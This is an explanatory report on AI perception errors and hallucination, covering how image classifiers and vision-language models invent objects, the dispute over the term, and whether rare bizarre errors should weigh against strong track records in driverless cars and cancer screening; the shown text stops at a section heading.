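# Machine perception errors, hallucination and how far to trust AI systems

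## What machine perception errors are and why some are called hallucinations

A machine perception error is a wrong report by a machine about what an image, a recording or some other sensor input contains. For example, a phone might file a photograph of a muffin under "dogs", or a dictation program might type a word nobody spoke. Researchers and journalists call some of these errors hallucinations, usually when a system reports, with apparent certainty, something that is not there. People disagree about whether the word fits and about how much such errors should count against acting on what an AI system reports.

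### From pixels to words

An image classifier is a program that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel, so a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high becomes about 150,000 values. The classifier is a neural network, a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger patterns such as fur or wheels, and the last layer produces one score for every label. The weights are set automatically during training, when a procedure compares the network's output with the right label for a very large number of pictures and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the right label scores a little higher.

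A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for label $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has only three labels and the scores are 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "skier". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The system reports a dog, and the 84% is its confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer. The formula does not ensure that answers with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time. The probabilities must also add up to one across the labels on the list, so even for a photograph of a teapot, the system divides the probability among dog, cat and skier, and may well assign nearly all of it to one of them.

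A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A common design cuts the image into small square patches and uses an image network to turn each patch into a list of numbers, in the same format that the language part of the model uses for words. The language part works on one sequence, the patches followed by the user's question. It computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Each word of the answer therefore depends on both the image and the words so far, and either can dominate. If forks appeared near plates often enough in training, "fork" is a likely continuation of "a plate of food with broccoli and a" almost regardless of the picture.

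That caption is real. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) reported it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, which compared programs that write one-sentence descriptions of photographs. The photograph contained no fork. To find out why the caption mentioned one, they trained two extra models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model's top prediction was fork. Programs that described more objects missing from the photographs also tended to make the mistakes a word-only model would make. The captioning programs were much simpler than current vision-language models, but they also built each sentence word by word from image features and the words already written.

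Errors also become more common under distribution shift, when the data a system meets in use differs from the data it was trained or tested on. Rohrbach and colleagues created a mild shift by ensuring that the pairs of objects in the test captions had never occurred together in training. In one program, the share of captions naming an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. Language Log's *AI hallucinations* (2018) describes an extreme case, in which Google's translation system received random strings of vowels, or one Japanese character repeated many times, and returned halfway sensible text. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often in ways people can't see, to make a system misread it.

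### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong label for something that is in the picture. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google altered a photograph of a yellow school bus in ways no person would notice, and a neural network classified the bus as an ostrich, according to Communications of the ACM. Classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered photographs, such as confusing similar breeds of dog.

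A system can also report an object that is absent. One of the captioning programs in the 2018 comparison described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", and the bench was an invention. Rohrbach and colleagues proposed a measure for this, CHAIR, which comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

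The bench caption mentions three objects (woman, phone, bench), so it scores one third on the first version and counts as one bad sentence on the second. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test contained an absent object, depending on the program. The usual quality scores, which compare a caption's wording with captions written by people, could miss the problem entirely. On one of them, CIDEr, the bench caption got 0.87 and a rival caption with nothing invented got 0.54. Training a program to raise its CIDEr score could make it invent objects more often. In one case, the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and depends on people having annotated the photographs properly, but researchers still use it. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to the much longer descriptions that vision-language models write.

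Some programs that reconstruct images invent detail on purpose. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a program for enlarging the tiny faces in surveillance footage. For each spot on a blurred face, the program searched a collection of sharp face photographs for the one that looked most similar at that spot when blurred to the same degree, and copied its fine detail. It then computed the sharp image that best matched both the copied detail and the blurred original. From a few slightly shifted pictures of 12 by 16 pixels, it could build a face of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels as each input. It added eyebrows and lips for which the input held very little evidence. The result often looked close to the real person, because faces resemble each other. On miscellaneous photographs, mostly outdoor scenes, the program did worse than ordinary smoothing.

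Baker and Kanade acknowledged that the process adds no new information. They also expected, but did not test, that someone asked whether they had seen the person before would answer with much more confidence after looking at the enlarged version. If they were right, the program makes witnesses more confident without giving them more evidence.

In the last kind of error, the model describes an image it never received. For example, a user asks a vision-language model about an X-ray, the upload fails, and the model describes an X-ray anyway. *MIRAGE* (2026), by Asadi and colleagues, calls such a description a mirage if it shows no sign of doubt. Most of the models they tested produced mirages readily.

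### Misreading a thing and reporting nothing

Philosophers of perception sort experiences by whether a person perceives a real thing and whether they perceive it accurately. Macpherson describes three kinds in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Hallucination*. In veridical perception, a person perceives the world as it is. In an illusion, the person perceives a real thing but gets something about it wrong, as with the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. In a hallucination, the person seems to perceive something but perceives nothing, as when Macbeth seems to see a dagger that isn't there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) illustrates the same division with the experience of seeming to see a red object, which may really be red, may be green, or may not exist.

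Macpherson warns against defining hallucination as inaccurate experience. Illusions are inaccurate too, and a hallucination can be accurate by luck. If a prankster put a real dagger exactly where Macbeth hallucinates one, and it looked the same, his experience would match the world but he would still be hallucinating. She also points out that many actual hallucinations are partial. Someone may see the room around them accurately but also see a cat on the carpet that is not there.

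All of this concerns experiences, and a classifier may have none, but the relation between a report and the thing it is supposed to be about carries over. On that basis, the school bus is a case of illusion, since there is a bus and the network misidentifies it. The mirage is a total hallucination, though it can be accurate. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that the wording of many test questions gives the answer away, so a model can be right about an image it never received. Macpherson's accurate hallucinations need a coincidence or a prankster, whereas a predictable question can produce them routinely.

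The bench is less clear. It seems to be a partial hallucination, like the cat on the carpet, but if a low wall behind the woman prompted the word "bench", then the program misread the wall, and the error is an illusion. Comparing the error with what an image-only model and a word-only model would have predicted, as Rohrbach and colleagues did with the fork, can give some evidence about which happened. The enlarged face is even harder to classify. The face is real, but the program has given it eyebrows of slightly the wrong shape, which could be a misreading of the real eyebrows or an invention of eyebrows the camera never recorded. Macpherson has the same difficulty classifying the Hermann grid, a pattern of black squares where grey patches seem to flicker at the white crossings, and she concludes that the distinction is clear enough despite such hard cases.

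AI researchers use the term differently. Asadi and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for ungrounded details added within a legitimate task, such as an extra object in a photograph the user did supply. They use "mirage" for cases where the model describes an input it was never given. By the philosophers' definition, the mirage is the purer hallucination. (A desert mirage is an illusion, because the traveller sees real light from the sky, bent by hot air, and mistakes it for water.) In this report, "hallucination" means a confident report of something that the input does not support. This includes the bench, the missing X-ray, the eyebrows once somebody presents them as recorded fact, and a guess that happens to be correct.

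### How the word spread

"Hallucination" was at first a favourable, or at least neutral, term in computing. Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023) traces it to models of biological neurons in the 1970s. Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, designed a network to settle into clean fingerprint patterns, so that a noisy print would produce the corresponding clean one. Baker and Kanade used the word similarly in 2000, when they wrote that their extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated". In these projects, hallucinating meant filling a gap in the data with what such data usually look like.

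The word's tone changed in the late 2010s. By 2017, machine translation researchers were complaining of fluent output that had nothing to do with the source text. In March 2018, Tom Simonite wrote in WIRED about AI's "hallucination problem", meaning adversarial examples. His main example was a doctored photograph that any person would recognise as two men on skis, but Google's image service labelled it a dog with 91% confidence. Language Log picked up the article almost immediately and extended the word to cases where a translation system turned nonsense strings into sentences. Rohrbach and colleagues published their work on absent objects that September. Within a year, the word had been used for two different faults, misreading a doctored photograph and reporting an absent bench because of learned associations. Under the philosophers' distinction, the skiing example is an illusion because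 the system misidentifies something that is really in the photograph.

In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for definitions of "AI hallucination" and found hardly any outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The term then spread widely, and "hallucinate" became a word of the year for 2023. Of the 3,753 records they found, 333 offered a definition, but the definitions differed and some contradicted each other.

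When applied to chatbots, the word "hallucination" also lost its tie to perception. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot claiming that the Mona Lisa dates from 1804. The claim conflicts with history, and no photograph or recording need be involved. The earlier *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) still compared the output with its source material. It separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be checked against it. If an article says a vaccine was approved in 2019 and a summary of it says 2021, the error is intrinsic. A fact that the summary adds and the article never mentions is extrinsic, and may be true. Everyday usage has mostly dropped this comparison with a source and calls any confident falsehood a hallucination. *AI is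 still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) uses the word for made-up quotations that a reporter published in a story.

### The dispute over the word

The most common objection to the term is that a hallucination is an experience, and these systems have none. Šekrst notes that their "hallucinations" do not so far correspond to any mental state. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) makes the same point about language models and attributes the errors to training data and the probabilistic way the models produce text. *Why “Hallucination”?*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, adds that the word brings in ideas of perception and consciousness that further confuse an already unclear subject.

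Maleki and colleagues report a further objection, which the psychiatrist Østergaard and a colleague raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They argued that the metaphor ties software failings to a symptom of mental illness and so works against efforts to reduce stigma. The University of Potsdam's *Zur kritischen Betrachtung des Begriffs Halluzination* (2025) summarises a paper on the term's history by Annette Gerstenberg, who also finds the usage misleading and potentially stigmatising.

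Tshilidzi Marwala makes a third complaint in the United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, arguing that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook" because it presents a predictable failure of a particular design as a quirk of the machine. This is plausible and seems testable, but Marwala offers no evidence that people who read "hallucination" blame manufacturers less than people who read "error".

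The proposed replacements also have problems. Confabulation, which Berberette and colleagues prefer as a general term, is the clinical name for producing false memories with no intention to deceive. It removes the suggestion that AI perceives things but keeps the link to illness. Marwala objects to "psychiatric poetry" but includes "model confabulation" among the suggested substitutes. Maleki and colleagues lean towards plainer terms such as "fact fabrication". On The Tech Humanist Show (2025), Anna Mills and Nate Angell recommended "mirage" for AI's mistakes in general, but a few months later Asadi and colleagues gave it a narrower sense, so the word now has two competing meanings. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all such terms, arguing that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the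 wrong comparison.

Ji and colleagues gave the best-known defence of the term "hallucination". They started from a medical definition, roughly a perception in a waking person without an appropriate stimulus from outside the body, and shortened it to "an unreal perception that feels real". They thought fluent text with no basis was close enough to this. The comparison is a stretch for chatbots, because the reader experiences only ordinary prose.

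The case for the word "hallucination" is stronger for systems that handle images and sound. Part of Østergaard's objection is that AI errors come from data and prompts, not from a missing stimulus, but when a model describes an X-ray it never received, the stimulus is missing. The word also separates reporting something that was never there from misreading something that was, a difference that "error" and "fabrication" blur. Knowing which happened can help a technician decide whether to check the camera or the patterns the model learned in training. The objections about experience and stigma still stand. They are reasons to use the word only for a relation between a report and its input, and to draw no conclusions from it about what goes on inside the machine.

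### Trust

The harm these errors do, whatever they are called, depends on what someone does with the output. Trust here means how far someone acts on a system's output without checking it, so it is more about conduct than feeling. A radiologist who calls a scan-reading program unreliable but signs off its reports without reading them still trusts it a great deal. Trust also comes in degrees, since a person can check everything, only the surprising answers, or nothing.

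Knowing about these errors does not automatically lower people's trust in AI systems. Axios reports that a journalist who covered AI lost the job in 2026 after publishing quotations that an AI system had made up. A description of a bench that isn't there reads as smoothly as a description of a real one, and Axios observes that polished answers still encourage people to assume they are correct.

Views differ on whether an AI system's confident reports of things that are not there should change how far people act on what it tells them. One view is that these errors should count exactly as much as any other mistake, so only the error rate matters. Another is that a bizarre error reveals something about the system that the error rate does not capture. Some researchers suspect that at least some bizarre errors come from real patterns in the data that people cannot see. One could also argue that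 people should place their trust in the checks around the machine rather than in the machine itself.

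## The view that only the error rate matters

Someone who judges an AI system by its track record compares its accuracy with that of the alternatives and relies on whichever is more accurate. On this view, an invented bench counts the same as a spaniel labelled as a terrier, unless it does more damage. The philosopher Alex John London, whom *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes, argues that anyone who wants people to trust medical AI must put its accuracy "relative to viable alternatives" at the centre. People make mistakes too, and Knowable Magazine puts their average error rate in reading diagnostic images at 3 to 5%, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide.

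### Reliable processes

The philosophical basis for this view is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Eyesight, memory and careful reasoning meet this standard, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork. The success rate needn't be 100%, but it must be well above 50%, and a higher rate makes the belief better justified.

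Goldman was writing about processes in people's heads, but the idea extends easily to a process that starts with a scan, runs through a classifier and ends with a doctor's belief. On this theory, the doctor can have good reason to rely on the classifier without understanding how it works, just as people had good reason to rely on their eyes long before anyone knew what a retina does.

Laurence BonJour raised a well-known objection in 1980. He imagined a man called Norman who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, yet most people feel that Norman isn't justified in holding it. A hospital that started using an untested program that happened to be excellent would be in much the same position. Reliabilists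 have several replies, but anyone deciding whether to act on a machine's output needs both a reliable machine and some evidence that it is reliable.

### The oncologist and the machine

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Trustworthy AI*, reject this view but give an example of what it implies. An oncologist judges that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. A medical AI, working from the same data, classes her as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the AI in 990 of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals for these rates are about 93.5% to 96.2% for the oncologist and 98.2% to 99.5% for the AI, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

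These are overall rates, and the question is who is right when the two disagree. Suppose both judged the same 1,000 patients, and let $x$ be the number of patients they both got wrong. There are only two possible answers, so they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong alone. The oncologist is wrong alone in $50 - x$ cases and the machine in $10 - x$. The machine is therefore right in this share of their disagreements:

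$$\frac{50 - x}{60 - 2x}$$

If the machine and the oncologist are never wrong about the same patient, $x$ is 0 and the share is 50 out of 60, or about 83%. If the oncologist is also wrong about all ten patients the machine gets wrong, $x$ is 10 and the share is 100%. So the machine is right in at least five out of six disagreements, however much their errors overlap. A hospital that always followed it would make 10 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 50.

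That is why a reliabilist favors the machine. The oncologist can give reasons and the machine can't, but this makes no difference because the 950 already reflects any effect of her reasons.

The oncologist has one good reply. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, point out that a doctor can put her own average in context because she knows whether she is tired, whether this is a textbook case, and whether she noticed something during the examination that never reached the AI. Suppose 400 of her 1,000 cases were textbook ones and she got only two of those wrong. Her accuracy on such cases is 99.5%, which is higher than the machine's average. But the machine may also do better than its average on textbook cases, so a fair comparison needs its record on those too.

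A reliabilist can accept all of this and ask for narrower records, but this raises the generality problem. The oncologist's belief comes from a process that could be described as judging cancer patients, judging textbook cases, or judging textbook cases late on a Friday. Each of these has its own success rate, and reliabilism doesn't specify which rate counts.

### Evidence beyond the success rate

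Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has developed a version of the theory for computers, which he calls computational reliabilism. He first applied it to simulations and then, with Karin Jongsma, to medicine. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), they argue that systems whose workings nobody can follow are less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars think.

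Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he treated reliability as the frequency of true outputs. He now prefers to treat it as a propensity, the algorithm's tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. This makes past success evidence of reliability instead of reliability itself, so other evidence can count as well.

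Durán calls this other evidence reliability indicators and compares them to the reasons for trusting a microscope. The makers used the laws of optics to build it, the person looking through it knows what to look for, and other scientists can accept or reject the observation. For algorithms, he sorts the indicators into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy, but also testing on unfamiliar data, sound handling of errors and a history of similar methods working. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.
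- Scientific practice covers whether the system draws on established knowledge of its subject and whether the right experts helped to build it.
- Social scrutiny covers debate, replication and trials. When a system called BenevolentAI picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19, other researchers warned that it could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team behind the proposal accepted limits on its use.

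Durán illustrates why accuracy alone is not enough with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that it would correctly rank a pair of photographs, one from each group, about 95% of the time. (Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, which is not quite the same.) When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the result still justifies no belief about anyone's criminality, because nothing in the system connects faces to any account of what crime is or why people commit it.

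This seems to go beyond the view that only the error rate matters. A strict defender of that view could accept most of the indicators as clues to future errors, but Durán says that no level of accuracy would make the face classifier trustworthy. The defender can reply that the network had a record only of matching labels in one collection of photographs, not of detecting criminality. The same reading fits another of Durán's examples, a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. That rating was statistically correct, but doctors wrongly assumed that the program was comparing patients who received the same care. In both cases the success rate is real, but it measures something other than what the user wants to know.

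### Opaque machines and opaque experts

Many people would still like to know how an AI system reaches its output before they act on it. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has argued that scientists can't properly vouch for results from an opaque AI system, because none of them can explain the criteria behind its individual classifications. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that nobody can fully explain the criteria behind a human expert's judgments either.

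Peters's example is a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked to defend the diagnosis, she points to the amyloid plaques in one region, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. These are good reasons, but she can't fully account for what happened in her brain, since irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced her without her noticing. Peters argues that if trust required full transparency, nobody could trust any scientist, which is absurd.

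Developers can give similar reasons for an opaque AI system. They can state how they trained it and how accurate it has been, and they can use other programs to highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced its answer. The highlights are sometimes wrong, but developers can test them, for instance by masking the highlighted region and checking whether the system performs worse.

Besides a good record, Peters wants developers to work with scientific experts, monitor their systems and provide explanations that are reasonably faithful to what the system does. So his argument removes one objection to judging machines by their results, but it doesn't show that only results matter. The argument from bizarre errors also relies on a weakness in the comparison between people and machines, which is that people have a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong and much less of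 how machines do.

### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has the best-documented safety record of any driverless fleet. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For human drivers they used police records, which they adjusted for unreported crashes and for the streets where the taxis operate. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. By the end of June 2025 the taxis had driven 96 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at 91% for serious-injury crashes and 80% for crashes with any injury.

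Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, and the human figures depend on its adjustments. But the differences are large, and Swiss Re, an insurer, found a similar pattern when it compared insurance claims in a study with Waymo. Waymo's cars had two claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

Deaths are harder to assess because they are so rare. American drivers cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that rate, the chance of its driving $m$ miles without a death would be $e^{-rm}$, where $r$ is the rate per mile. To bring that chance down to 5%, the fleet would need to drive

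$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation in 2016. A record can be very convincing about injuries and still say little about deaths.

The regulator's files also describe some odd failures by Waymo's cars. In December 2023 two of them hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. In May 2024 an empty taxi drove into a utility pole in an alley because the software had rated a collision with the pole as doing little damage. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo issued another recall in December 2025, after cars in Austin drove past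 school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

Only the collisions with gates and chains look like plain failures of perception, in which the system probably missed a thin barrier or misread it as something it could drive through. The pickup is a mixed case, since the cars detected it but misjudged how it would move, partly because it was pointing the wrong way. With the pole, the system misjudged the harm, and with the buses, the mistake was in what the car did next. None of the four was a hallucination, meaning a report of something that wasn't there. A car that brakes for an imaginary obstacle usually hits nothing, so crash figures are a poor guide to how often that happens.

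Someone who holds that only the error rate matters would say that the totals already include these incidents, and that the fleet was still crashing less than people do. The regulator nevertheless investigated several of the incidents. This can be consistent with the view, because an odd failure often has a single cause that engineers can fix in every car at once, so investigating it is an efficient way to lower the error rate further.

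### Breast-cancer screening

The driving comparison relies on an estimate of what human drivers would have done, which a randomised trial doesn't need. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the usual tests of a model don't show whether doctors who use it make better decisions, and that ideally a clinical trial would settle this.

MASAI, a Swedish study of AI in breast-cancer screening, is one of the largest trials of this kind. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

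| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because screening is supposed to catch them. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, a difference that could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did.

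The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. Longer follow-up can help distinguish these possibilities.

The table also shows why a single success rate can mislead. Fewer than 8 women in every 1,000 had cancer, so a program that declared everyone healthy would be right more than 99% of the time but useless. Defenders of track records therefore need to count missed cancers and false alarms separately. They also need to specify whether the record belongs to the AI alone or to people working with it. MASAI tested radiologists working with an AI system, so its results don't justify removing the radiologists.

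### Where a record stops applying

Defenders of the view accept that a track record supports trust only under conditions like those in which the system earned it. Statistical theory gives an exact form to both the support and its limit. Suppose developers test a finished model on $N$ new cases. The chance that its success rate on the test differs from its true accuracy by $\delta$ or more is at most

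$$2e^{-2N\delta^2}$$

With 1,000 test cases, the chance that the measured error rate is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. This bound is guaranteed only if the developers drew the cases at random from the population the model will face and didn't use them to build or choose the model. Whether benchmark scores meet these conditions is a separate question.

Grote and colleagues describe several ways in which the conditions can change or the record can mislead. The world may change, as when the Covid-19 virus mutated and some of its early symptoms stopped being useful for prediction. The model's own output may cause the change, as when an epidemic forecast leads a government to alter its lockdown policy. A model may have learned a shortcut that works only in the original setting. One program that sorted huskies from wolves relied on snow in the background, and some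 medical models have used notes in the margins of scans. Someone may also feed the model an adversarial example.

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) gives the example of a face-recognition system that worked well until people began wearing surgical masks. Durán argues that if people keep wearing masks, the system no longer counts as reliable, even though its earlier successes with uncovered faces were genuine. He thinks something similar happened to Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best.

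The same limit applies to the stronger records. MASAI tested one AI system in one region of Sweden. Waymo's figures come mostly from city streets in warm places, so they are little help in predicting how its cars would drive in a Minneapolis blizzard. They also cover many versions of the software, and each update, including the ones that fixed the faults with gates and school buses, starts with no miles of its own. The earlier miles still count, but how much depends on how similar the new version is to the old.

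Buijsman (2023) argues in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* that reliability should be measured over a limited range of similar cases, since an AI system can be reliable within a sizeable range but unreliable over all possible inputs. That seems right, but a narrower range contains fewer past cases, which makes the success rate less certain. A hospital that buys a new scanner has no record of how the AI system performs on that machine's images, so it must decide whether they are similar enough to the old scanner's images for the old record to apply.

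## The view that bizarre errors weaken trust even when they are rare

Some philosophers think that a single error can be bad enough to count against its source, however good the source's record. René Descartes gives a version of this idea in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), where he looks for beliefs that nobody could doubt. He starts with the senses, which have sometimes misled him, and he thinks it prudent never to trust completely anything that has deceived him even once.

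Descartes immediately raises an objection to his own rule. The senses mislead people about things that are very small or far away, but that seems no reason for him to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. To doubt that, he would have to be like the madmen who insist that their heads are made of clay or that they are gourds. He later finds deeper grounds for doubt, in dreams and then in the possibility of a powerful deceiver, but the objection is good practical advice, because someone who knows when a source fails can go on trusting it the rest of the time.

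Descartes also says that he is doubting for the sake of knowledge, not action, and that his old opinions remain "highly probable". Trusting a machine is a matter of action, so one deception is not enough reason to stop. His example of the madmen is harder to answer, because most people would hesitate to rely on a man who thinks he is a gourd, even about the weather or the price of bread, though he may be right about both.

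### Roger and the hippopotamus

In a 2020 talk about neural networks, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys described a man called Roger who names what photographs show. Roger is almost always right about cubes, so people assume he knows a cube when he sees one. Then he looks at a photograph of a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought this would shake people's confidence in Roger's beliefs about cubes generally, even though it barely changes his success rate. Durán quotes Humphreys as saying that serious enough errors can undermine the belief that someone "truly knows what they are talking about".

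A little probability shows how one error can matter so much. Suppose people are 99% sure that Roger recognises cubes in the normal way. They allow a 1% chance that he relies on some other cue, such as the lighting, that happens to go with cubes in these photographs. Suppose also that someone who recognises cubes would make this kind of howler once in a million photographs, and someone relying on the other cue once in a thousand. After the howler, the odds that Roger relies on the other cue are

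$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1/1{,}000}{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10 \text{ to } 1$$

or about 91%. If Roger had instead called a slightly squashed box a cube, both explanations would have predicted the mistake about equally well, and the odds would hardly have moved.

The numbers are invented, but a reliabilist can accept the reasoning. Roger's record was evidence of how he would do on new photographs, and the howler is evidence that his success may not carry over to photographs with different lighting. It also matters that Roger is a person, because people assumed from the start that he sees cubes as they do, and after the howler they can no longer assume this. Someone who relies on a neural network purely because of its test results never made that assumption.

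### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who devised the example of the oncologist and the machine, generalize Roger's howler into a category they call strange error. A strange error has two properties. The first is subtlety, which means that the error results from a change to the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant to the task. The second is radicality, which means that the answer would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. A network made such an error when it took a school bus for an ostrich after an invisible change to the image.

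Strange errors overlap with adversarial examples, but somebody has to design an adversarial example, and it may cause only a modest mistake, such as confusing two breeds of dog. Strange errors can also happen by accident, as with the unaltered photographs in the ImageNet-A collection.

Many hallucinations are not strange in this sense. A captioning program that added a fork to a plate of broccoli made a reasonable guess, and a person describing the meal from memory might have made it too. Describing an X-ray that the system never received is bizarre, but a missing image is not a subtle change, so this error doesn't meet the first half of the definition. Anyone who thinks such mirages damage trust needs a broader definition of bizarreness.

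Radical errors also require a wide range of possible answers. A program that only answers "cancer" or "no cancer" can be badly wrong, but neither answer would be bizarre. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore expect strange errors in medicine mainly from systems that choose among many diagnoses. They imagine one that can identify hundreds of neurological conditions from brain scans and reports meningitis in a patient with a tumour because of some inscrutable pattern in the data.

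Proponents of this view begin their argument against relying on error rates with how people judge each other. A hospital can usually compare two radiologists by their error rates alone, but only because everyone involved makes similar errors and so already has a good idea of what the radiologists' errors were like.

People lack that experience with machines. Someone who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, because people think of the two as similar. A network may arrange its labels differently, so that its second choice for a cube is something no person would consider. People also can't spot the risky inputs by looking, because they don't notice the changes that cause errors, or would dismiss them. If a hospital considers only the error rates, 10 per 1,000 patients for the machine and 50 for the oncologist, it assumes that the machine's errors are the kind humans make.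 Rathkopf and Heinrichs call this a subtle form of anthropocentrism.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, make a similar point about language models. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of what a person knows and become more common with tiredness. Someone who gets calculus wrong will often admit to not knowing calculus. Because people can guess where such mistakes will occur, they can prepare for them, as casinos do by rotating their dealers and hospital staff do by counting the instruments after surgery. Schneier and Sanders say a language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and that it sounds equally confident either way. They give no measurements, and they acknowledge that some of the oddity is more human than it looks. For example, rephrasing a question can change a model's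 answer, just as it can change the result of an opinion poll.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend studying the errors carefully rather than distrusting machines across the board, which they consider equally mistaken and equally anthropocentric. They also argue that if nobody could have anticipated a strange error, there may be nobody to hold responsible for the harm, so injured patients should be able to get compensation without anyone being found at fault.

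The caution is justified because the argument doesn't establish whom the missing information would favor. Details of the machine's errors could make the oncologist look better, but they could also show that all ten errors were trivial.

### A limit on strangeness

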